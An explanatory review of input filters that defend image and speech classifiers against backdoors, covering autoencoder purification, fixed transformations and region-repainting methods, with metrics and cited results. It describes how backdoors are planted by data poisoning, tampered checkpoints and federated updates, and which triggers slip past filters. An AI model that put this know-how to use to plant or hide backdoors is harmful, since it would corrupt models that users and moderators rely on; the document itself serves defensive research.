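# Input filters against backdoored neural networks, and whether they stop semantic triggers

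## Backdoored models, triggers and the filter in front of the model

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the trained model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example in *BadNets*. Their network classifies American road signs about as accurately as one without a backdoor, but it classifies a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

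Input purification puts a filter in front of the model and, unlike some other defences, leaves the model and its training data unchanged. The filter may be as simple as a blur or as elaborate as a second neural network. It transforms every input and is meant to destroy any trigger while keeping the content. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

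Let f be the model, x an image, y its correct label and T(x) the same image with the trigger added. A backdoored model gives f(x) = y on ordinary images and f(T(x)) = t on triggered ones, where t is the label the attacker wants. With a filter g in place, the model receives g(x) instead of x, and the defender wants both f(g(x)) = y and f(g(T(x))) = y. The defender normally does not know T, so cannot design g to undo that particular trigger. Instead, g has to disrupt many kinds of triggers and leave everything else intact.

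### How a backdoor gets into a model

Researchers have most often studied backdoors planted by poisoning the training data. Large datasets come from the open web, and in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out that an outsider need only put corrupted data online and wait for bots to collect it. A typical poisoned example pairs an image containing the trigger with the label the attacker wants. The network learns this association like any other pattern in the data, and it may not need many examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, and the trigger then worked more than 90% of the time.

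A dishonest supplier has an easier job because it controls the whole training process. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it to their own task. Adapting the model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network, which recognised American signs, and retrained it on Swedish ones. It scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of an honestly trained network. On Swedish signs carrying the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the honestly trained network.

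An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights, the stored numbers that determine what a network computes. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate route because cleaning the training data does not prevent it. Another opening is federated learning, in which many participants each train a copy of a shared model on their own devices and send back the changes. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant could plant a backdoor in the shared model by sending back manipulated changes.

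Ordinary testing misses backdoors because the test images contain no trigger. A careful buyer measures the model's accuracy on held-out images and accepts the model if the score is high enough, but that score does not measure how the model behaves on triggered inputs. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues measured an average error of 0.48% for a backdoored network and 0.50% for a clean one. A buyer choosing on accuracy alone would have taken the backdoored network, which mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits in the way the attacker intended. Their backdoored road-sign network had an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for the clean one, but classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the team stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.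 A larger test set would help only if it happened to include the trigger, and an attacker has every reason to choose a trigger that it will not include.

Downloaded models were still a security concern in late 2026. In *Trained to betray*, a post about coding agents, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) tampered with published vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. A hidden trigger then got images past content moderation in 93% to 100% of cases, while the models remained accurate on ordinary images. There is less evidence of real attacks. Microsoft described another hidden backdoor technique for AI agents in the same week as its post on coding agents,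 and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the company had not seen attackers use it.

### What the defender can see and do

How much a defender can do depends on their access to the model. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the defender has the model's weights and perhaps its training data. With grey-box access, the defender has partial resources, such as some of the weights, a validation set, or a stand-in model. With black-box access, the defender can only submit images and see the model's answers.

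Anyone who rents a model through an online service normally cannot see inside it. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for object detectors (networks that draw boxes around the things in a picture), assumes that the defender can only query the model, has none of the training data and no triggered images, and knows nothing about the attack. Since the defender cannot tell which inputs carry a trigger, the filter has to treat all of them, and its side effects reach ordinary users.

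Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the defender has some clean data. *BadActs* (2024) assumes a defender who does not know where the model came from, which label the attacker is targeting or what the trigger looks like, but who has a small clean validation set. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) does not use such a set. It criticises an earlier filter for needing harmless data distributed like the model's own, which it calls "a restrictive condition rarely met in practical black-box scenarios". That seems too pessimistic for an organisation that takes its own photographs and can vouch for them, but it is fair for one whose only images came from outside after the model went live, since some of those may already contain the trigger.

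A filter that needs no clean data can still depend on a component that the defender has to trust. The filter that Yu and colleagues built relies on a separate image-tagging model, which they assume is free of tampering. Any filter with a learned component requires a similar assumption about where that component came from. For example, a defender who trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer, needs to know that the training images are clean.

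Instead of filtering, a defender who has the model's weights can inspect them for signs of tampering or try to repair the model. According to Pogorelec, inspection is reliable only with the original, unmodified weights for comparison. *BDFirewall* (2025) classes repair as a white-box method, so it requires access to the model's internals. A defender without that access can still detect and reject suspicious inputs. This may be enough for an entry gate that can send doubtful cases to a guard, but it works poorly for a service that has to process every image. As Yu and colleagues object, a detector leaves the trigger in place, and the input stays unusable. A filter needs no weights and lets the model answer every input, but it adds delay and alters harmless images, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that some triggers survive such transformations.

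### Pixel-level triggers and semantic triggers

A pixel-level trigger is a pattern, noise or distortion that the attacker adds to an image, whatever the image shows. The simplest is a patch, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of a stop sign, or one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. A patch covers only one part of the image and can be tiny. Yu and colleagues tested their filter on patches of 2 by 2 pixels in images of 32 by 32, less than half a percent of the area.

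A blended pattern instead covers the whole image, as when a cartoon of Hello Kitty is laid over a photograph so faintly that the photograph still dominates. Chen and colleagues were early users of blending. Yu and colleagues test both blended noise and a blended cartoon, the cartoon at a strength of one tenth. They call the cartoon version "Semantic Blended" because the added picture shows something recognisable. The name can mislead, because the overlay is the same whether the photograph shows a frog or a lorry. It is still a pixel-level trigger, so removing it does not show that a filter can stop triggers that belong to the scene.

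An image-warp trigger bends the photograph very slightly instead of adding a pattern. Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced it in *WaNet*, reasoning that people notice something that does not belong in a picture more quickly than a small change in geometry. In their inspection test, people failed to recognise 38.6% of the warped images as manipulated, compared with 1.4% to 8.7% for four older kinds of trigger, including patches and blends. Inspecting a sample of inputs by eye is therefore a weak check.

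An input-specific trigger is a pattern that changes with each image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator to produce such patterns and made them non-reusable, so the pattern for one image does not activate the backdoor on another. This undermines defences that search for a single recurring trigger. An input filter does not need to find the trigger, so the variation alone should affect it less, but it still has to destroy every version of the pattern.

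A semantic trigger is a feature of what the image shows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The stripe is painted on the car, so nobody has to edit the photograph, and even pictures from people uninvolved in the attack can trigger the backdoor. This makes it hard to build a filter, because the stripe is part of the content the filter is supposed to keep.

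### Three measures

Judging a filter takes three numbers, all of them measured with the filter in place.

- Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered images that the model gets right: how often f(g(x)) = y.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered images on which the model does what the attacker wanted: how often f(g(T(x))) = t.
- Poisoned accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model nevertheless gets right: how often f(g(T(x))) = y.

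People quote attack success rate first, but on its own it makes bad filters look better than they are. A filter that turned every image uniform grey would reduce the rate to zero, provided the model didn't give grey images the attacker's label. But the filter would also make the service useless, which a drop in clean accuracy would reveal.

The attack success rate also depends on the choice of test images. If some of them belong to the attacker's class, a correct answer counts as a success for the attacker. With ten equally common classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would then show an attack success rate of 10%. Dabholkar and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the number of images on which the model does not behave as the attacker wants when the trigger is absent.

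An invented example shows why poisoned accuracy is needed too. A road-sign classifier has a backdoor that makes it classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. A tester passes 100 stickered stop signs through the filter and into the model, which classifies 2 as speed-limit signs, 70 as stop signs and 28 as something else, such as warning signs. The attack success rate is 2%, so the attack has failed to produce the error it was designed for. But the poisoned accuracy is 70%, which means the model still misclassifies 30 of the 100 stop signs. A car that depends on the model is hardly safer if a stop sign is classified as a warning sign instead of a speed-limit sign.

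Gu and colleagues also consider an untargeted attack, which aims only to make the model wrong whenever the trigger is present. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so the attack success rate equals 100% minus the poisoned accuracy. In the example, the attack success rate is 30%.

Clean accuracy can help the tester find the source of the 28 errors. If the filtered model also gets only about 70 of 100 ordinary stop signs right, the filter is probably damaging all images, with or without a trigger. If it gets 95 right, the problem is specific to the triggered images. Some of the trigger may have survived, or the sticker may have covered part of the sign that the filter could not restore. Covering part of the sign can lower accuracy considerably even without a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues tested a network without a backdoor on signs with stickers, its average accuracy fell from 90% to 82%.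 For a patch trigger, it is therefore fairer to compare poisoned accuracy with the score of a model without a backdoor on the same triggered images than with the score on clean images, if the tester has such a model.

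## Building an autoencoder filter

An autoencoder trained only on clean images tends to reconstruct such images well and other patterns badly. The defender uses this autoencoder as the filter, expecting it to distort any trigger so much that it no longer activates the backdoor. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) proposed this defence in *Neural Trojans* ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor), and most later autoencoder filters are variations on their procedure.

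### From clean images to a working filter

The defender starts by collecting clean images like those the model will receive in use. Liu and colleagues used 60,000 handwritten digits. The images didn't need labels, because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. They did need to be clean, because an autoencoder trained on triggered images would learn to reproduce the trigger too.

A much smaller collection may be enough. In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) trained filters on 7,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then on fractions of that number. One of their filters lowered the model's clean accuracy by 7.7 percentage points when trained on all 7,000 images and by 11.3 points when trained on only 350. The attack success rate was 3.1% with the full set and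 4.7% with the smaller one. Both runs had the same number of training steps. When the team instead kept the number of passes through the images the same, which meant far fewer steps on the smaller set, the filter lowered clean accuracy by 27.8 points. A defender with few images should therefore keep the number of steps fixed and let the number of passes grow.

Next, the defender chooses the width of the narrow layer, which limits how much the autoencoder can record about an image. If the layer is too narrow, the output loses details that the model needs, but if it is too wide, the autoencoder can copy everything, including the trigger. Do and colleagues compared four layouts on CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers. The ranges below cover five kinds of pixel-level trigger: patches, blended noise, blended pictures, input-specific patterns and image warps.

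| Numbers in the middle layer | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 33–41 | 4–15% |
| 2,048 | 9–10 | 2–11% |
| 8,192 | 6–8 | 1–11% |
| 8,192, with skip connections | about 0 | 99–100% |

Skip connections carry detail from a network's early layers straight to its late ones. Designers of image-restoration networks like them because they keep the output sharp. In a filter they are a serious mistake, because they also let the trigger bypass the middle layers. A tester who looked only at clean accuracy would have picked the layout with skip connections, even though it stopped almost no triggers.

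The table also shows that "narrow" can be misleading, because the middle layer in the best layout has more numbers than the image itself. That layer still loses information, partly because it reduces the picture to a coarse 8 by 8 grid and partly because this filter's training penalises it for keeping detail, as explained below. So a defender can't set the width by counting numbers alone, and has to try several layouts and measure each.

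Training then adjusts the weights of the autoencoder g to make its output as close as possible to its input. Liu and colleagues minimised the squared reconstruction error,

E = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

where x₁ to xₙ are the clean training images and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. The factor of one half only makes the calculus tidier. At each step, the training program works out how E would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers E fastest. It stops when E no longer falls.

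This error weights every pixel equally, whether or not it matters for the label. One pixel that is wrong by 4 adds as much to E as sixteen pixels that are each wrong by 1. The autoencoder may therefore remove a small mark that distinguishes two road signs while barely increasing E, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the model will still recognise the image.

The defender places the trained filter in front of the model. Because training the filter doesn't involve the model, the same filter can be used with any model that takes images of the same kind and size, though the defender should measure its performance again with each one.

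To evaluate the filter, the defender needs clean images that the autoencoder has not trained on. Do and colleagues held out 3,000 of their 10,000 images for this. Measuring clean accuracy also requires labels, but a defender without them can count how often the filter changes the model's answer, which shows how much it disturbs ordinary use. Attack success rate and poisoned accuracy are harder to measure because they require triggered images, which the defender of a suspect model normally doesn't have. Researchers avoid this problem by testing on models whose backdoors they know. Do and colleagues chose between settings by comparing poisoned accuracy, which drops if the trigger gets through or if the filter destroys the image's content.

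### Why unfamiliar patterns come out distorted

An autoencoder with a narrow layer cannot reproduce every possible image. It learns to preserve differences that are common among the clean training images, because doing so greatly reduces the reconstruction error E. Preserving a pattern that never occurs in those images would not reduce E, so the network reconstructs a new pattern as some combination of the common differences.

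This can be stated exactly for a linear autoencoder, which only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. If its narrow layer holds k numbers, E is lowest when the autoencoder keeps the k directions in which the clean images are largest on average and discards all others. A direction is a pattern of pixel values, and the autoencoder records how much of each kept pattern an image contains.

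Take images of four pixels, listed as top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. Suppose that in every clean image the two top pixels are equal and the two bottom pixels are equal, like a bright sky over dark ground: (6,6,2,2). Two directions are enough to describe all such images:

u = (1,1,1,1)/2 and v = (1,1,−1,−1)/2

The first measures overall brightness and the second measures the contrast between top and bottom. The filter is

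g(x) = (u·x)u + (v·x)v

where u·x means multiplying the matching entries of u and x and adding the results. For the clean image (6,6,2,2), u·x is 8 and v·x is 4. The filter adds 8u = (4,4,4,4) to 4v = (2,2,−2,−2) and returns (6,6,2,2), exactly as it should. In effect, it replaces each row with the row's average.

An attacker now brightens the bottom right corner by adding the trigger (0,0,0,4). Because the filter is linear, its output for the altered image is its output for the clean image plus its output for the trigger, so we can work out the trigger's output separately. For the trigger, u·x is 2 and v·x is −2, so the filter returns (1,1,1,1) + (−1,−1,1,1) = (0,0,2,2). Half of the added brightness stays in the corner, and the other half spreads to its neighbour.

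Whether that is enough depends on the backdoor. The filter turns the triggered image (6,6,2,6) into (6,6,4,4). A backdoor that responds to a corner brighter than its neighbour will stay inactive, because the two pixels are now equal, but one that responds to any extra brightness in the corner may still react. The ground also now has a brightness of 4 instead of 2, and this change in content could lower poisoned accuracy even if the attack fails.

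Another attacker uses the trigger (2,2,−2,−2), which brightens the top row and darkens the bottom one. It has the same strength as the corner trigger, because the squares of its entries also add up to 16. Here u·x is 0 and v·x is 4, so the filter returns 4v = (2,2,−2,−2), which is the trigger unchanged. Adding the trigger to a plain grey image (4,4,4,4) gives (6,6,2,2), which is identical to the clean picture of sky and ground. No filter can remove the trigger from the first image and preserve the second, because both are the same input.

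The defender could narrow the filter further and keep only u. That removes the contrast trigger completely, since the trigger has no component along u, but it also removes every difference between clean images along v. The filter now turns both (6,6,2,2) and (2,2,6,6) into (4,4,4,4), so a model behind it can no longer distinguish a bright sky over dark ground from the reverse.

So for the filter to distort a trigger, the trigger must differ from the patterns the filter keeps, not just be absent from the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found the same weakness in anomaly detection, where a large reconstruction error is taken as a sign that an input is abnormal. They showed that linear autoencoders can perfectly reproduce inputs far from anything in the training data, and their experiments on tables and photographs found similar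 failures in non-linear ones. In the four-pixel case, the filter returns (600,600,200,200) unchanged, although it is a hundred times brighter than the clean image.

Defences that use reconstruction error to find triggers have the same problem. *MROP* (2026), a defence for networks that encode images for transmission, treats an image as triggered if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, and only then searches for the trigger's pixels. In the four-pixel filter, the corner trigger adds a squared error of 8, so a suitable threshold would catch it. The contrast trigger adds no error, so it would pass at any threshold.

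### The original experiment with printed fours

Liu and colleagues considered a company that buys a trained network and knows nothing about how the seller trained it. They built ten backdoored networks and one clean network to read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The backdoored networks also trained on 864 images of the digit 4 printed in various computer fonts. The first learned to label every printed 4 as 0, the next as 1, and so on up to 9. Without a filter, the networks gave printed fours the attacker's label 99.2% of the time. On handwritten digits, the backdoored networks averaged 97.77% accuracy, close to the clean network's 97.97%.

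The team then placed an autoencoder with three hidden layers in front of each network and tested it on 10,000 handwritten digits and 1,016 printed fours. The filter disabled 90.2% of the triggers, leaving an attack success rate of 9.8%. Average clean accuracy fell from 97.77% to 95.41%, which raised the number of misread digits from about 223 to 459 in every 10,000. The clean network's accuracy fell less, from 97.97% to 96.97%.

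The 90.2% figure understates how well the filter worked. Suppose a filter removed the backdoor's influence completely, so that all ten networks gave the same answer to any given printed 4. That answer would match the attacker's chosen label for exactly one of the ten networks, so the average attack success rate would be 10%. The remaining rate of 9.8% is therefore about what a perfect filter would leave, and it does not mean that one trigger in ten got through.

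A more informative result is that, with the filter in place, the backdoored networks gave the same output as the clean network on 96.8% of printed fours, so the backdoor made almost no difference. The networks may still have misread the fours, however. Liu and colleagues note that some redrawn images were too distorted for a person to tell which digit they showed, and do not report poisoned accuracy.

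The trigger in this experiment was a whole image from a different source, a printed 4 given to a model that normally received handwriting. The autoencoder had to redraw the entire image using the handwriting it had learned, with no handwritten digit underneath to recover. A filter against patches, by contrast, must remove a small mark and keep the rest of the picture. In this respect, a printed 4 is closer to a semantic trigger than to a patch.

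Researchers nonetheless now cite the paper as a defence against pixel patterns. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists it among the classical methods that apply simple transformations to disrupt trigger patterns. The evidence for that use comes from later work by Do and colleagues, who, like Liu and colleagues, trained a filter on reconstruction error alone. They tested it on five pixel-level attacks. On handwritten digits, the filter reduced the attack success rate to between 1% and 4%. On CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 1% for blended noise to 36% for blended pictures, so success on digits is weak evidence of success on photographs.

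The 2017 paper also tested two alternatives, whose drawbacks help explain why someone might choose a filter. A detector built from decision trees caught 99.8% of printed fours but also rejected 12.2% of ordinary digits. Retraining the networks on 12,000 handwritten digits cut the attack success rate to 5.9% but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Both methods need labelled data, and retraining also needs access to the weights. The autoencoder needs only unlabelled clean images and the ability to process inputs before they reach the model.

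### Training the filter together with the model

Reconstruction error ignores what the model does with the filtered image. Do and colleagues therefore added the model's answer to the training objective. Their basic filter minimises

−log p(y | g(x)) + λ₁‖g(x) − x‖

where p(y | g(x)) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label y after filtering, and λ₁ sets the weight of the reconstruction error. The first term is small when the model is confident and right, so the filter can no longer drop a tiny but decisive detail for free. The new term also helped against some triggers. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the success rate of image warps from 35% to 5%. Against blended pictures it made no useful difference, with 36% before and 37% after.

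Their variational filter adds pressure to forget. An ordinary autoencoder turns each image into fixed numbers in its middle layer. A variational autoencoder produces an average and a spread for each of these numbers and passes on a random draw. Training then adds a penalty,

λ₂ KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q(z|x) is the distribution from which the network draws the middle-layer values z for image x, and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve for each value. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. If every image had the same bell curve, the penalty would be zero, but the draw would carry no information about the image. Recording a detail means moving away from that curve and paying for it, so training keeps the detail only if it improves the model's answer or the reconstruction by more than the penalty.

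The weight λ₂ controls how much the filter compresses images, without changes to its layers. When Do and colleagues set it very low, clean accuracy and attack success rate were both high because nearly everything passed through. They settled on 0.003. At that setting, attacks using blended pictures on CIFAR-10 succeeded 10.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the basic filter, but the loss of clean accuracy grew from 4.8 to 7.5 points. The compression doesn't distinguish a trigger from any other detail that contributes little to the answer.

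Training on artificial triggers is meant to make the adversarial filter more selective. A second network, the generator, makes these triggers, which are patterns added to clean images. Training rewards the generator when the model gives the filtered image a target label, chosen at random from the wrong ones. It rewards the filter for restoring the original image and the correct label. The two networks train in turns, so the filter faces harder patterns as it improves.

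Do and colleagues found that this arrangement can fail. As the filter improved, the generator sometimes made ever larger triggers, until too little of the original image remained for the filter to learn to restore it. After they capped the trigger's size, the adversarial filter cut the success rate of blended pictures on CIFAR-10 to 2.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points, better than the variational filter on both measures. On GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, the corresponding success rates were 7.5% for the adversarial filter, 12.1% for the variational one and 52.3% for the basic one, and none lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

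All three filters require more from the defender than the 2017 design does. To train them, the defender needs correct labels for the clean images, the model's output probabilities, and its gradients, which show how those probabilities would change with each pixel of the input. An online service that returns only a label doesn't provide the probabilities or the gradients.

Do and colleagues also proposed a way to use the filter while avoiding its damage to ordinary images. They run the model on both the original image and the filtered one. If the answers agree, the system returns that answer; otherwise, it marks the image as triggered and discards it. On CIFAR-10, this comparison with the adversarial filter discarded 8% to 9% of clean images and let through 1% to 6% of triggered ones, depending on the attack. On road signs, it discarded less than 1% of clean images but let through up to 8%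 of triggered ones.

Comparing the model's answers with and without the filter helps only if the system discards images on which the two differ. Returning the filtered answer for those images would be the same as using the filter alone, because the output would always match the filtered answer. Like other detectors, the comparison step therefore suits only a system that can refuse inputs. It also doubles the number of calls to the model, and it misses any trigger that survives the filter, since the backdoor then produces the same wrong answer both times.

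The comparison step is most useful when triggers are large. A large patch or heavy noise hides so much of the picture that even a filter that disables the backdoor cannot restore the content, and poisoned accuracy falls sharply. Discarding such an image is usually better than guessing what it showed. Do and colleagues found that their variational filter with the comparison step missed fewer than 7% of images with large patches and fewer than 2% of those with strong noise, but also discarded 10% to 15% of clean images.

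Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that, as long as the model's labels keep their meaning, a filter can preserve clean accuracy only if the filtered image looks much like the original to the model, which limits how much the filter can disturb a trigger. Their design, REFINE, combines an autoencoder with a fixed table that reassigns the labels. The autoencoder might turn photographs of cats into images that the model labels as lorries, and the table would then translate "lorry" back into "cat". The autoencoder can therefore change images drastically. The defender needs clean images distributed like the model's training data, though not their labels, and must train the autoencoder with the model in the loop. Checking poisoned accuracy is especially important with REFINE, because if the backdoor activates, the table may translate the attacker's label into some third class, and the attack success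 rate would count that wrong answer as a success for the defence.

### Training the filter on a known trigger

A defender who already knows the trigger can train an autoencoder to remove it, as in Kwon's (2025) *Defending Deep Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attack by Using De-Trigger Autoencoder*. The autoencoder is trained on clean images and on copies with the trigger added, and it must output the clean image for both. For the triggered copies, the reconstruction error changes from ‖g(x) − x‖² to ‖g(T(x)) − x‖², where g is the autoencoder and T adds the trigger. This trains the autoencoder to remove the trigger, so the defense no longer relies on reconstruction happening to distort it.

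Like Do and colleagues, Kwon treats a change in the model's output after filtering as a sign of a trigger. This method detected 91.5% of triggered images on MNIST, 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 82.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Accuracy on ordinary images was 96.1%, 91.2% and 89.6% respectively.

These are good results, but the method requires knowledge that defenders rarely have. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tested the design independently, notes that the defender must know both the trigger's pattern and its location. Using the method is realistic after an incident, if investigators have recovered the trigger and the organisation can't replace the model immediately.

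The same study tested a denoising autoencoder, which needs no knowledge of the trigger. It learns to remove random noise added to clean images, in the hope that it will treat an unknown trigger as noise too. Both filters reduced most attack success rates but badly damaged ordinary images. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, clean accuracy fell from about 64% to 26% with the denoising autoencoder and to 19% with the de-trigger autoencoder. The classifiers had learned from a handful of artificial images that summarise a larger dataset, so they may have been unusually sensitive to filtering. Even so, the results show that a filter built to remove a known trigger can do great damage to clean images.

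Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, adapt the idea to networks that recognise spoken commands. They posted the paper in July 2026, though it dates from a 2024 conference. Their filter starts with a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy a recording has at each moment and frequency. Speech fills only some cells, and a trigger such as a whistle or a high-pitched pulse often fills others. The autoencoder therefore outputs a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every cell, rather than redrawing the recording. The filter multiplies the spectrogram by this mask, then turns the result back into sound. Ideally, the mask is 1 where speech is stronger than the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

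A detector decides which recordings go through the filter. It mixes each recording with other sounds several times and checks whether the model's output changes. The output usually changes for ordinary speech, but a recording with a trigger tends to keep the attacker's label. Setting the detector's threshold requires clean recordings, and Xin and Lv used 1,000. They then trained the autoencoder on 100 recordings that the detector had flagged, each paired with a clean recording, typically of the same word.

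They tried three kinds of trigger on two datasets and two recognition networks. The attack success rate fell from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. Poisoned accuracy varied much more. It was between 86% and 95% for environmental noise and for a 6 kHz pulse (which they call ultrasonic, although people can hear that frequency). For random noise, it was about 61% on the harder dataset, where the model had to recognise ten spoken commands.

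Xin and Lv also put clean speech through the filter to see what happens when the detector flags a harmless recording. With the filter for random noise, accuracy on the ten commands fell to about 60%, almost the same as on filtered poisoned recordings. This suggests that the remaining errors come from damage to the speech rather than from what is left of the trigger. Random noise spreads over the whole spectrogram, so a mask that removes it also removes much of the speech. For the other two triggers, filtering lowered accuracy on clean recordings by 0.6 to 10.6 percentage points.

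Xin and Lv compared their all-or-nothing target mask with a graded one that keeps part of the energy in cells where speech and trigger overlap. The graded mask preserved more speech but also left more of the trigger, and the backdoored networks responded to what remained.

SpeechGuard needs the model's output probabilities, which its detector uses to measure how much the answers vary, but the defender does not need to know the trigger in advance or see inside the model. Purification cannot stop the first attacks, because the autoencoder can be trained only after the detector has caught about 100 triggered recordings and someone has established what the speakers actually said, so that each recording can be paired with a suitable clean one. Until then, the defender can only reject the recordings that the detector flags.

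## Choosing another kind of filter

Defenders who have no clean images for training an autoencoder can use a fixed operation, such as shrinking the image, or a large image-generating network that someone else has trained on ordinary photographs. Some filters change every image in the same way, some look for a suspicious region and repaint only that, and some add noise to the image and then restore it.

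### Shrinking, flipping and blurring

A backdoor often responds to particular pixel values in a particular place, so a small change to either may keep the backdoor from activating. ShrinkPad, which Li, Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, shrinks the image slightly and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. A patch in the bottom right corner becomes smaller and smoother, and moves a few pixels from its usual position.

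Flipping mirrors the image, so a patch on the right moves to the left. It discards no detail, but it barely moves a patch in the middle. It can also change what an image means, for example by turning a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign.

Blurring replaces each block of neighbouring pixels with their average. With 2-by-2 blocks, one pixel that is too bright by 4 becomes four pixels that are each too bright by 1. But a solid 6-by-6 square aligned with the blocks comes out unchanged. The blocks therefore have to be large compared with the trigger, and large blocks erase details that the model needs.

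These operations require no training, no clean images and no access to the model, but they can reduce accuracy. In *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) blurred images carrying three kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10's small images, blurring cut the average attack success rate to 8.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.6% to 52.0%. On Imagenette, which has larger images, clean accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 81.8%, but the average attack success rate was still 42.8%.

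A stronger transformation isn't always safer. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran ShrinkPad at a weak and a strong setting. The strong setting lowered the attack success rate from 52.1% to 36.0% on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, but raised it from 45.0% to 57.9% on CIFAR-10.

Fixed transformations work better when a second network repairs the damage. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten operations, including rotation, cropping and JPEG compression, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Shrinking an image to half its size and enlarging it again reduced attack success the most. Their filter therefore shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail.

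The filter then queries the protected model. If the label has not changed, the filter removes one band of frequencies at a time, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and checks whether any removal changes the label. If none does, it treats the image as clean and returns the original. The frequency step matters for triggers that spread smoothly or in waves across the whole image, because these survive resizing. For two such triggers on CIFAR-10, resizing alone left attack success rates of 95.3% and 94.4%, while both steps together reduced them to 22.6% and 11.1%.

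### Finding the suspicious region and repainting it

Blurring changes the whole picture even if the trigger covers only a few pixels. Februus, which Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe proposed in 2020, is designed to change only the part with the trigger. It uses the model's internal values to compute a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the predicted label. It then cuts out the hottest region and fills the hole using a generator, a network trained to produce realistic image content.

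Februus needs the model's weights to compute the heat map and clean images to train the generator. It also depends heavily on the quality of the heat map. When Sun and colleagues tested it on road signs, the attack success rate was 38.0% with one method of computing the map and 14.6% with another. On photographs of faces, it reduced clean accuracy from 95.5% to about 65%, probably because the hottest region of a face without a trigger is the part that identifies the person.

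Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE to find the region without access to the model's internals. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The autoencoder divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid and can often reconstruct a recognisable picture when three quarters of the squares are missing. It has already been trained on ImageNet photographs, so the defender needs no images of their own.

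BDMAE hides a random three quarters of the squares, lets the autoencoder repaint them, and asks the protected model for a label. After many repetitions, it gives each square two scores:

- The image score is high if the repainted square looks different from the original, since the autoencoder is unlikely to recreate a trigger that has nothing to do with the rest of the picture.
- The label score is the share of all trials in which the square was hidden and the label changed. Hiding a sticker on a stop sign, for instance, may change the answer from "speed limit" to "stop".

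The average of the two scores is still noisy, because each trial hides many harmless squares along with the trigger. BDMAE therefore runs ten more rounds, hiding connected groups of high-scoring squares. If the label changes, it raises the scores of the hidden squares and lowers those of the other candidates, and it does the opposite if the label stays the same. It then repaints only the squares with the highest scores, up to a quarter of the image.

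On CIFAR-10, this reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the model classified about 91% of triggered images correctly. The method worked less well when there were many similar classes. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, and to 59.0% with a smaller masked autoencoder.

BDMAE can fail completely when there is no trigger region to find. When Shi and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 1.1% for a patch but 99.9% for a blended pattern covering the whole image.

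TRIM, the filter in *Beyond Small Patches* from September 2026, tests regions that follow the outlines in the picture instead of squares on a grid. A segmentation network first divides the image into objects, parts of objects and patches of texture. TRIM sets aside any region larger than a quarter of the image, because it probably contains the main subject or the background. It repaints each remaining region separately, queries the model, and marks the region as suspicious if the answer changes. TRIM then returns to the original image and repaints all suspicious regions together.

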